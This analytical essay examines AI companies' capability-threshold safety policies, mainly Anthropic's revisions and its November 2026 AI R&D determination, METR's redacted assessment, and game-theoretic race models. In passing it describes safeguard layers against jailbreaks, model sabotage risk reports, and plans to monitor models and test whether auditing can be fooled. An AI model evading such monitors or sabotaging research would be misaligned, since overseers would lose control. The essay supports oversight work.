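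Finally, a company can draw a line before it has a commercial reason to put it somewhere convenient. By the time a model reaches the threshold, customers may be waiting for it and a rival may be about to release its own. In the second part of his commentary, Mowshowitz writes that outsiders saw Anthropic's safety levels mainly as a way to make the company do what it had agreed to do even when this became expensive, or at least admit that it had not. Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. Anthropic credits the policy with prompting it to develop better filters for weapons-related content, because staff knew they needed such safeguards before they could launch a model.

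### How a line can go wrong

A sharp line gives people a reason to stop just short of it. Many French labor regulations apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. A developer might likewise keep a model barely under a limit, or divide a dangerous ability between two models that each pass the tests.

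Thresholds are often meant to make companies stop short of them, though, just as a driver who slows to 64 has obeyed a speed limit of 65. The problem arises when a company lowers the test score without lowering the ability, for example by testing less thoroughly. This is probably the greater risk in AI, because developers cannot yet control a model's abilities precisely enough to aim just below a threshold. Requiring the company to act unless its tests show that the model has not crossed the threshold guards against this.

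Harsh consequences also give a company a reason to find that its model has not crossed the line. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, list this among the company's own reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, reaching the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. This could have misled the public about the risk. The temptation is greatest with borderline models, which honest staff could classify either way.

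Abolishing the line removes only part of this incentive, because a company that publishes a general assessment of its risks still has to reassure customers, investors and regulators. Mowshowitz, citing another critic of the policy, argues instead that if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. On this view, someone outside the company should decide whether a model has crossed the line. Milder consequences for crossing it would also help, because the company would have less to gain from finding that a model had not.

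Another danger is that people will take "below the threshold" to mean "safe" and overlook risks that the threshold does not cover. Traffic law deals with the same problem by combining a rule with a standard. Someone who drives at 60 in thick fog can break the law even where the limit is 65, because drivers also have a duty to suit their speed to the conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a weaker version of this standard, in which the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where it has made no commitment to do so.

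A company's early thresholds also reflect what people feared at the time. Anthropic's first policy called for ASL-3 safeguards if a model showed early signs that it could survive and replicate on its own. By October 2024 the company had decided that this level of ability did not warrant those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. In July 2026 it had to settle a case that its AI R&D threshold had left unclear, in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, keeping the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since the trend might continue without accelerating.

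Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it was "extremely hard" to specify crisp, sensible thresholds years in advance. He considers it a kind of success that companies learned this from voluntary policies, before governments had written bad thresholds into law.

Holden Karnofsky has moved in the same direction. He argued for if-then commitments in 2024 and later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky now thinks it is a mistake to make specific commitments, because companies know too little to choose them wisely and will regret some of them. He prefers ambitious public goals. His views may have changed less than it appears, because Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the policy, recalls that Karnofsky had always described the commitments as looser than many of Anthropic's staff did.

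Mowshowitz replies that anyone who dislikes being bound could make the same argument. He agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly and before it had to, but he thinks the company has replaced commitments with discretion, so outsiders must decide how much to trust its leaders. Karnofsky complained that people had treated the old policy as a set of hard promises, but Mowshowitz thinks the anger that follows a broken promise was "exactly the enforcement mechanism".

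A company needs to be able to correct a bad threshold, or it will waste effort on the wrong safeguards, but if it can change a threshold at any time, it has hardly committed itself to anything. The timing of changes therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic has to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect, so it could in principle raise a threshold the day before a model would have crossed it. It could prevent this by applying any looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

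### Tiers, safety arguments and risk reports

One alternative is to draw several lines, each with a moderate consequence. Suppose the right strictness of safeguards rises evenly from 0 to 100 as a model's ability rises from 0 to 100. A single line at 50, with no safeguards below it and full safeguards above, is wrong by 25 points on average. Four evenly spaced lines that each add a quarter of the safeguards reduce the average error to about 6 points. They also reduce the temptation to misjudge a borderline model, because crossing any one line adds only a quarter of the safeguards.

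OpenAI's High and Critical levels work this way, as do Google's tracked and critical levels. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to add a threshold for AI research somewhere between the abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 and the dramatic acceleration that the company's current threshold describes. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding requirements, might be sensible.

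Graded tiers lose little accountability, because outsiders can still check whether a company does what each tier requires. Their main limit is that the tests are imprecise. If a new tier began at a time horizon of 4 hours and at every doubling after that, METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, would cover five tiers. Many tiers also bring back the frog-boiling problem, because no single step looks alarming.

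Written safety arguments give a developer much more freedom. It has to show that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but it can use any relevant evidence, including how well its filters resist attack, who might steal the weights, and whether the model tends to deceive people. A good safety argument could therefore be more accurate than any capability threshold, since equally capable models can differ greatly in all of these respects.

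The loss of accountability is correspondingly large, because no observable event counts as a failure. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always produce an argument it finds convincing if the matter is important enough to it. He also asks whether people who trust Anthropic to judge its own arguments would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to do the same. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Mowshowitz warns that a government with a veto over new models could use it as leverage for other purposes. He wants more concrete requirements until there is a process that people can trust.

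A company can also publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and safeguards, and decide case by case whether to go ahead. Anthropic has done this since February. Such a report can cover dangers that have no threshold and models used only internally. Its conclusions don't automatically trigger any action. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky considers this an advantage because companies are more likely to report honestly and completely if a bad finding doesn't block anything.

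That may be true, but it also means that a company can admit to a serious risk and carry on. Williams and Freund doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk while justifying the model's release would alarm people as much as a pause would. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Even so, they welcome the reports on balance, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow.

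All of these alternatives still use some kind of line. Without one, a developer would owe the public a full safety argument for every model, even a chess program. Anthropic still uses capability thresholds to mark when it thinks developers should make a strong argument. It must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI R&D threshold.

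Under US merger law, companies must report most deals above a certain dollar value, and officials then judge whether a deal may substantially lessen competition. The dollar value is arbitrary, but setting it slightly too high or too low does little harm because it only determines which deals the officials examine. A capability threshold can be equally rough if crossing it leads to closer scrutiny instead of an automatic pause. But that scrutiny protects people only if those who carry it out have the power to stop the model.

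## What happened when models reached a threshold

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had reserved for models that might help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models, so under its policy it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google made similar decisions within three months.

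### Biological weapons

Anthropic had published a plan for these protections, known as ASL-3, seven months earlier. It described four layers of defense against misuse. Safeguards would vary by user and use. Classifiers would scan requests and answers in real time and could intervene while the model was still writing. Slower, more thorough monitoring would check for anything the classifiers had missed. Staff would also search for jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to block them. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve any access to them.

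In this case, the threshold did affect Anthropic's decisions. Staff knew which finding would require the safeguards and started building them before they had that finding, so Anthropic could release the model with the safeguards in place instead of holding it back.

Anthropic also loosened one security requirement shortly before it had to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop any sophisticated insiders. The previous version had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. That is plausible, but a company that defines its own safeguards can always find a plausible reason to relax one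 it will soon have to meet.

In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as having High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm and called the decision precautionary. It added the safeguards its framework requires at that level, including monitors that check conversations for dangerous biological content. In August, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for weapons uplift. The model could help with some stages of an attack. Google considered the evidence inconclusive on whether the model had reached the critical level, but took precautions.

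All three companies acted without being sure that their models had reached a threshold, but they gave up little by doing so. Each could keep selling its model and block only a narrow set of questions that few customers ask. The cases are therefore weak evidence that a company would also act while unsure if it had to stop development.

A threshold can also lead a company to install a safeguard without ensuring that it keeps working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its misuse filters.

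By late 2026 Anthropic was judging models separately against its two biology thresholds, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The second judgment depends partly on the stricter wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026. Under the old wording, which required only significant help, Mythos 5.2 might have crossed the threshold.

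Crossing the higher threshold would not have stopped the release either. Under its current policy, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It would also identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting them.

### Cyberattacks

In February 2026, OpenAI classified a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was also the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software flaws, so the ability was no surprise. OpenAI again acted as a precaution without definitive evidence of a dangerous capability, in this case automating an attack from start to finish. It added its most extensive cyber safeguards up to that point and gave vetted security professionals fuller access.

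In September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the top level. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and also during development for a Critical one, so the classification affected how it handled Astra before any customer could use it.

In the first half of 2025, Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google then examined the model more closely, as its framework calls for.

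### How Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its AI R&D threshold repeatedly as its models have improved. The table shows the main stages.

| Version | Date | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels with separate safeguards |
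| 3.0 | February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition: the pace of progress in AI capabilities must double, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace relative to progress without significant AI contributions, with further acceleration likely |

The entry-level threshold was the first to become hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it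 had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold. The change probably saved Anthropic little work, since the company was already doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required. But it meant Anthropic never had to declare whether its models had reached a level it was finding hard to rule out.

Anthropic's February risk report relied on thin evidence, including a survey of how the company's staff used the model. METR reviewed the report in May and objected to the survey's small sample, its broad answer options and Anthropic's counting of one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since February, including METR's own tests of the model.

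The remaining threshold, dramatic acceleration, depends on what counts as normal progress. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth in one would be a 1,225-fold increase, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In the current policy's example, a doubled pace is an 81-fold increase in a year, which is only about 1.2 years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. The new definition is therefore easier to meet if progress without AI's help would now be slower than it was in that period. In other respects it is harder, because the pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without AI's help and must seem likely to keep increasing.

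Anthropic describes the April revision in its changelog as mostly a clarification but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold. The July revision took effect on July 8, and the company's next risk report assessed its models as they stood a week later.

### Evidence of a speed-up before November

In mid-2026 Anthropic published several measures of how much Claude was helping its staff. Tom's Hardware reported that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make a training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

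These figures do not show that AI progress doubled. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Faster coding also speeds up only the coding part of research.

A reported fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos is also hard to interpret. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gives the claim a precise meaning. If AI speeds up all of an employee's work fourfold, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI and having staff who do four hours of work every hour, without AI and without tiring. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

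In August, Anthropic published its next risk report. Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this conclusion than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate of the acceleration as just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would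 have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by then, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

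The answer depended on a difference of about 2 percent, between 1.97 and 2, in a quantity that nobody can measure that precisely. Two careful assessors could easily have reached opposite verdicts from the same data. The public wording also mattered because someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined a much larger gap.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its assessment on November 5, alongside its review of the risk report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data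 analysis.

METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline its requests for data and redact anything not already public. METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to, but it did see their benchmark scores. Brinsa explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as the released ones by using the dates when most employees got access. The scores matter because a company may be using its best model for research months before outsiders learn about it.

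Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

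When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the acceleration that followed.

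The unreleased models strengthened the case that the trend had really changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could explain the data as a single jump at Mythos followed by normal progress. The newer internal models do not fit that explanation. He also traces how the estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model and then 1.9 in METR's assessment. (A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

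METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. This was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

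Even if METR's central figures are right, it is unclear whether they meet Anthropic's threshold, which requires a pace twice what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Suppose the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the threshold.

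Ajeya Cotra reached a different conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She summarizes the test as whether the pace has doubled, plausibly because of AI, from the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that test. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

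Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's 81-fold example, if computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3). That would normally take three years, at threefold a year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that researchers would now need to work around ten times as fast, though this figure is very uncertain.

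This is close to the average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match is weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights another METR finding, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because the threshold is met only if the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

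Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely. METR was allowed to disclose where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, but sometimes could not describe the missing evidence clearly without revealing it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse this reasoning and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

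Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is real if faster progress is itself the danger, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to withhold the evidence as they approach this threshold.

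### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in a prospectus, the document a company has to file before it sells shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions:

- **October 26:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- **November 2:** Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time before.
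- **November 10:** Anthropic wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On November 9, one day before the third version, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

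The two statements are compatible because Anthropic assessed a single model in the system card, but in the prospectus it assessed the pace of progress across models, including ones that did not yet exist. The policy allows Anthropic to consider future models because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

Suppose progress up to Mythos 5.2 had been 1.9 times the relevant baseline, and Anthropic expected its next two models to raise the figure to 2.3. Mythos 5.2 would not show a doubling, but Anthropic would still meet the threshold because it expected one. These figures are invented, since Anthropic has not published its own.

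Counting expectations makes sense because by the time a benchmark trend has doubled, the research that caused it is finished, and its results may already be helping to build the next model. A company that waited for the trend would apply its safeguards too late. This concern is practical, since Anthropic has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecast, however, because they have not seen it. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Anthropic also did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. By November 12, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, although Anthropic had promised to publish more on acceleration soon.

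Anthropic as a company had crossed a capability threshold, although none of its individual models had. In the biology and cyber cases, a company tested a particular model and then decided how to release it. Here there was no particular model to restrict, so the response had to apply to how the company works.

### What the determination required

Once Anthropic meets this threshold, its policy sets out five things that the company will do:

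- **Security research:** complete ambitious "moonshot" projects aimed at protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- **Monitoring:** log all critical AI development activity in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behavior by employees or models.
- **Alignment tests:** systematically examine how Claude tends to behave, partly by studying the model's internal workings, and have specialists try to fool the company's own auditing methods.
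- **Safeguard tests:** become better at finding jailbreaks internally than all the outside participants in its established bug bounty programs combined.
- **Reporting:** publish the status and findings of this work in its risk reports, with at least one independent outside reviewer.

The monitoring plan addresses a danger that Anthropic described in the prospectus. As the company uses Claude to speed up its own work, it may lose sight of some processes until no person or group can easily understand and control them.

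None of the five measures is a pause, and some of the work had begun before the determination. Anthropic had launched its security projects by April, and METR had already reviewed the August risk report's section on automated research. The determination made such work obligatory but set no deadline, and Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The rules on outside review also contain a gap. They require a full review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the AI R&D threshold. Since Anthropic based its determination on future models, it could argue that no current model is highly capable and that this rule does not yet apply. Anthropic would still have difficulty avoiding a review altogether, because the broader promise of outside review in the list above has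 no such condition.

Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to RAND SL4, a level designed to resist most operations by the most capable state hackers. Developers should also be able to show that their own staff could not misuse the models, with controls that apply even to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these measures unilaterally, and its promises to delay development at this threshold depend on what its competitors are doing.

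The same determination would have had larger consequences a year earlier. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Dramatic acceleration was a separate threshold in that version, and crossing it required security stronger than ASL-3. Without that security in place, Anthropic would have had to stop. By November 2026, crossing the threshold no longer determined whether Anthropic could continue, only what it had to monitor and disclose.

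### Criticism and Anthropic's position

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement about Anthropic on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading. In it, the institute condemns Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI that can build itself, and calls for limits on the company's political influence. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf among the signatories.

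Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called Anthropic the worst offender in taking risks with recursive self-improvement. He accused its leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage. The claim about investors is Tegmark's, but the prospectus does show that Anthropic was offering shares while warning that it might lose control over parts of its research.

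Anthropic acknowledges the danger. Two months before the determination, Dario Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. The company disagrees with its critics about whether it should stop alone. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rival companies at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a halt by one company would change who was in the lead but have no broader effect.

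## Why rivals' progress weakens a commitment made alone

A company makes a unilateral commitment when it promises to pause at a threshold whatever its rivals do. How much it loses by keeping that promise depends heavily on whether they pause too. If they do, the company loses time but keeps its competitive position. If they carry on, it may lose customers, staff and influence over how the technology develops.

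### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Imagine two companies with equally capable models each decide whether to pause or proceed, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows invented payoffs, with company A's first.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **A proceeds** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 10 by proceeding and 6 by pausing. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and nothing by pausing. Proceeding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both proceed and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't help, because a company that trusts its rival's promise gains even more by breaking its own.

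Now suppose that both companies fear a catastrophe enough that a joint pause is worth 12 to each of them, while the other payoffs stay the same. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 12p to A on average, and proceeding is worth 10p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better whenever p is above one half. A promise can hold here, because neither company wants to break its own promise if it believes the other's. But if each thinks the other will probably proceed, both will still proceed.

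People who disagree about pausing often disagree about which of these games the companies are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a central part of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper rejects that case, arguing that racing increases the risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race. If the lead in the first game were worth 5 instead of 10, a company would pause whenever it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to pause.

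Trust is harder to establish among many companies. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all four pause is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). If a single holdout would make the pause fail, the company would proceed even in the more favorable game.

### The "racing to the precipice" model

Developers can also cut corners without abandoning safety completely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up:

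- Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, which the model picks at random, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

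Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The next table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2, so capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
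| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. Greater enmity raises it because losing becomes more painful. Extra teams usually raise it too, because a team with many rivals will probably lose and so has less to fear from winning carelessly. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and they are less likely to win against many competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar link between weakness and risk-taking.

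The most surprising result is that knowing the teams' relative capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2. It would prefer the resulting chance of success, almost 20 percent, to defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.3 and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster. Teams that do not know how close the race is cannot adjust their safety levels to it in this way.

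This is awkward for threshold policies, which rely on companies publishing what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend secrecy in every case, because secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent when each team knows both capabilities and 56 percent when each knows only its own.

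A later model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is more pessimistic about the effect of fear. It argues that when the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hurt everyone, a worse catastrophe does not give companies more reason to wait, although investors usually do wait longer when they could lose more. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway faces the same catastrophe whether it goes first or second. Only the advantage of going first differs, so a catastrophe ten times as bad would not change its choice.

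In the game where a joint pause was worth 12, fear had the opposite effect because pausing together could prevent the catastrophe. Which of the two results applies depends on whether a company believes its restraint would affect anyone else's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and Lauwaert, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

The 2013 model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one AI system after another and can respond to their rivals. It leaves out governments and courts, and its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no real developer does. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and talented staff, and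 that early safety work can prepare a company for regulation. Because of these simplifications, the percentages in the table are not forecasts, but the model does show how competition could lead well-informed, rational teams to accept risks that none of them would want.

### Why a sincere promise may not be kept

A company may sincerely promise to pause if a model reaches a capability threshold, and still have good reason to break that promise later. Suppose that in 2023 a company thought there was a 20 percent chance that it would ever have to pause, and that it would lose 10 units of value if it did. Its expected loss was 2 units, so the promise was worth making if it brought 3 units' worth of public trust, recruitment and goodwill from regulators. When a model reaches the threshold, the company faces the full loss of 10 and has already had most of the benefits. Economists call this time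 inconsistency. Rivals make the problem worse because a company loses more by pausing when they are close behind.

The company will keep its promise to pause if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain from proceeding. In the first game, a company gains 4 by proceeding when its rival pauses and 2 when its rival proceeds, so a penalty above 4 would make pausing the better choice in both cases. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 8.

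Reputation can provide some of this penalty. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old pause commitment raised the reputational stakes, since releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They still thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Reputation matters most to a company that expects to need it for a long time. Suppose the two companies play the first game repeatedly, and each pauses until the other breaks its promise, after which both always proceed. A company that breaks its promise gets 10 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 6 in every round. Keeping the promise is the better choice only if the competition has at least a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round. A company that expects automated research to decide the race within a year or two has much less reason to protect its reputation.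 Promises that rely on reputation may therefore be weakest at the AI R&D threshold.

Law can impose a larger penalty and, because it also binds rivals, makes them less likely to proceed. A voluntary policy is easier to escape because the company that wrote it may be able to revise it instead of breaking it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the board of directors could approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body.

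Existing liability law may still discourage companies from weakening their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that if a company installs a safeguard and later weakens it, it would struggle to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. They compare this to a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

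Companies can also bind themselves through contracts, which give someone else the right to sue. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 race model with a contract in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This makes winning less valuable, much like reducing the value of the lead from 10 to 5 in the two-company game.

All these penalties depend on someone noticing the breach. Anthropic's version 2.2 called for a roughly annual outside review, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether the model was dangerous. Stronger verification would also reassure rivals, and it need not create the danger in the race model, because an inspector could confirm that a company's safeguards are in place without revealing how capable its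 models are.

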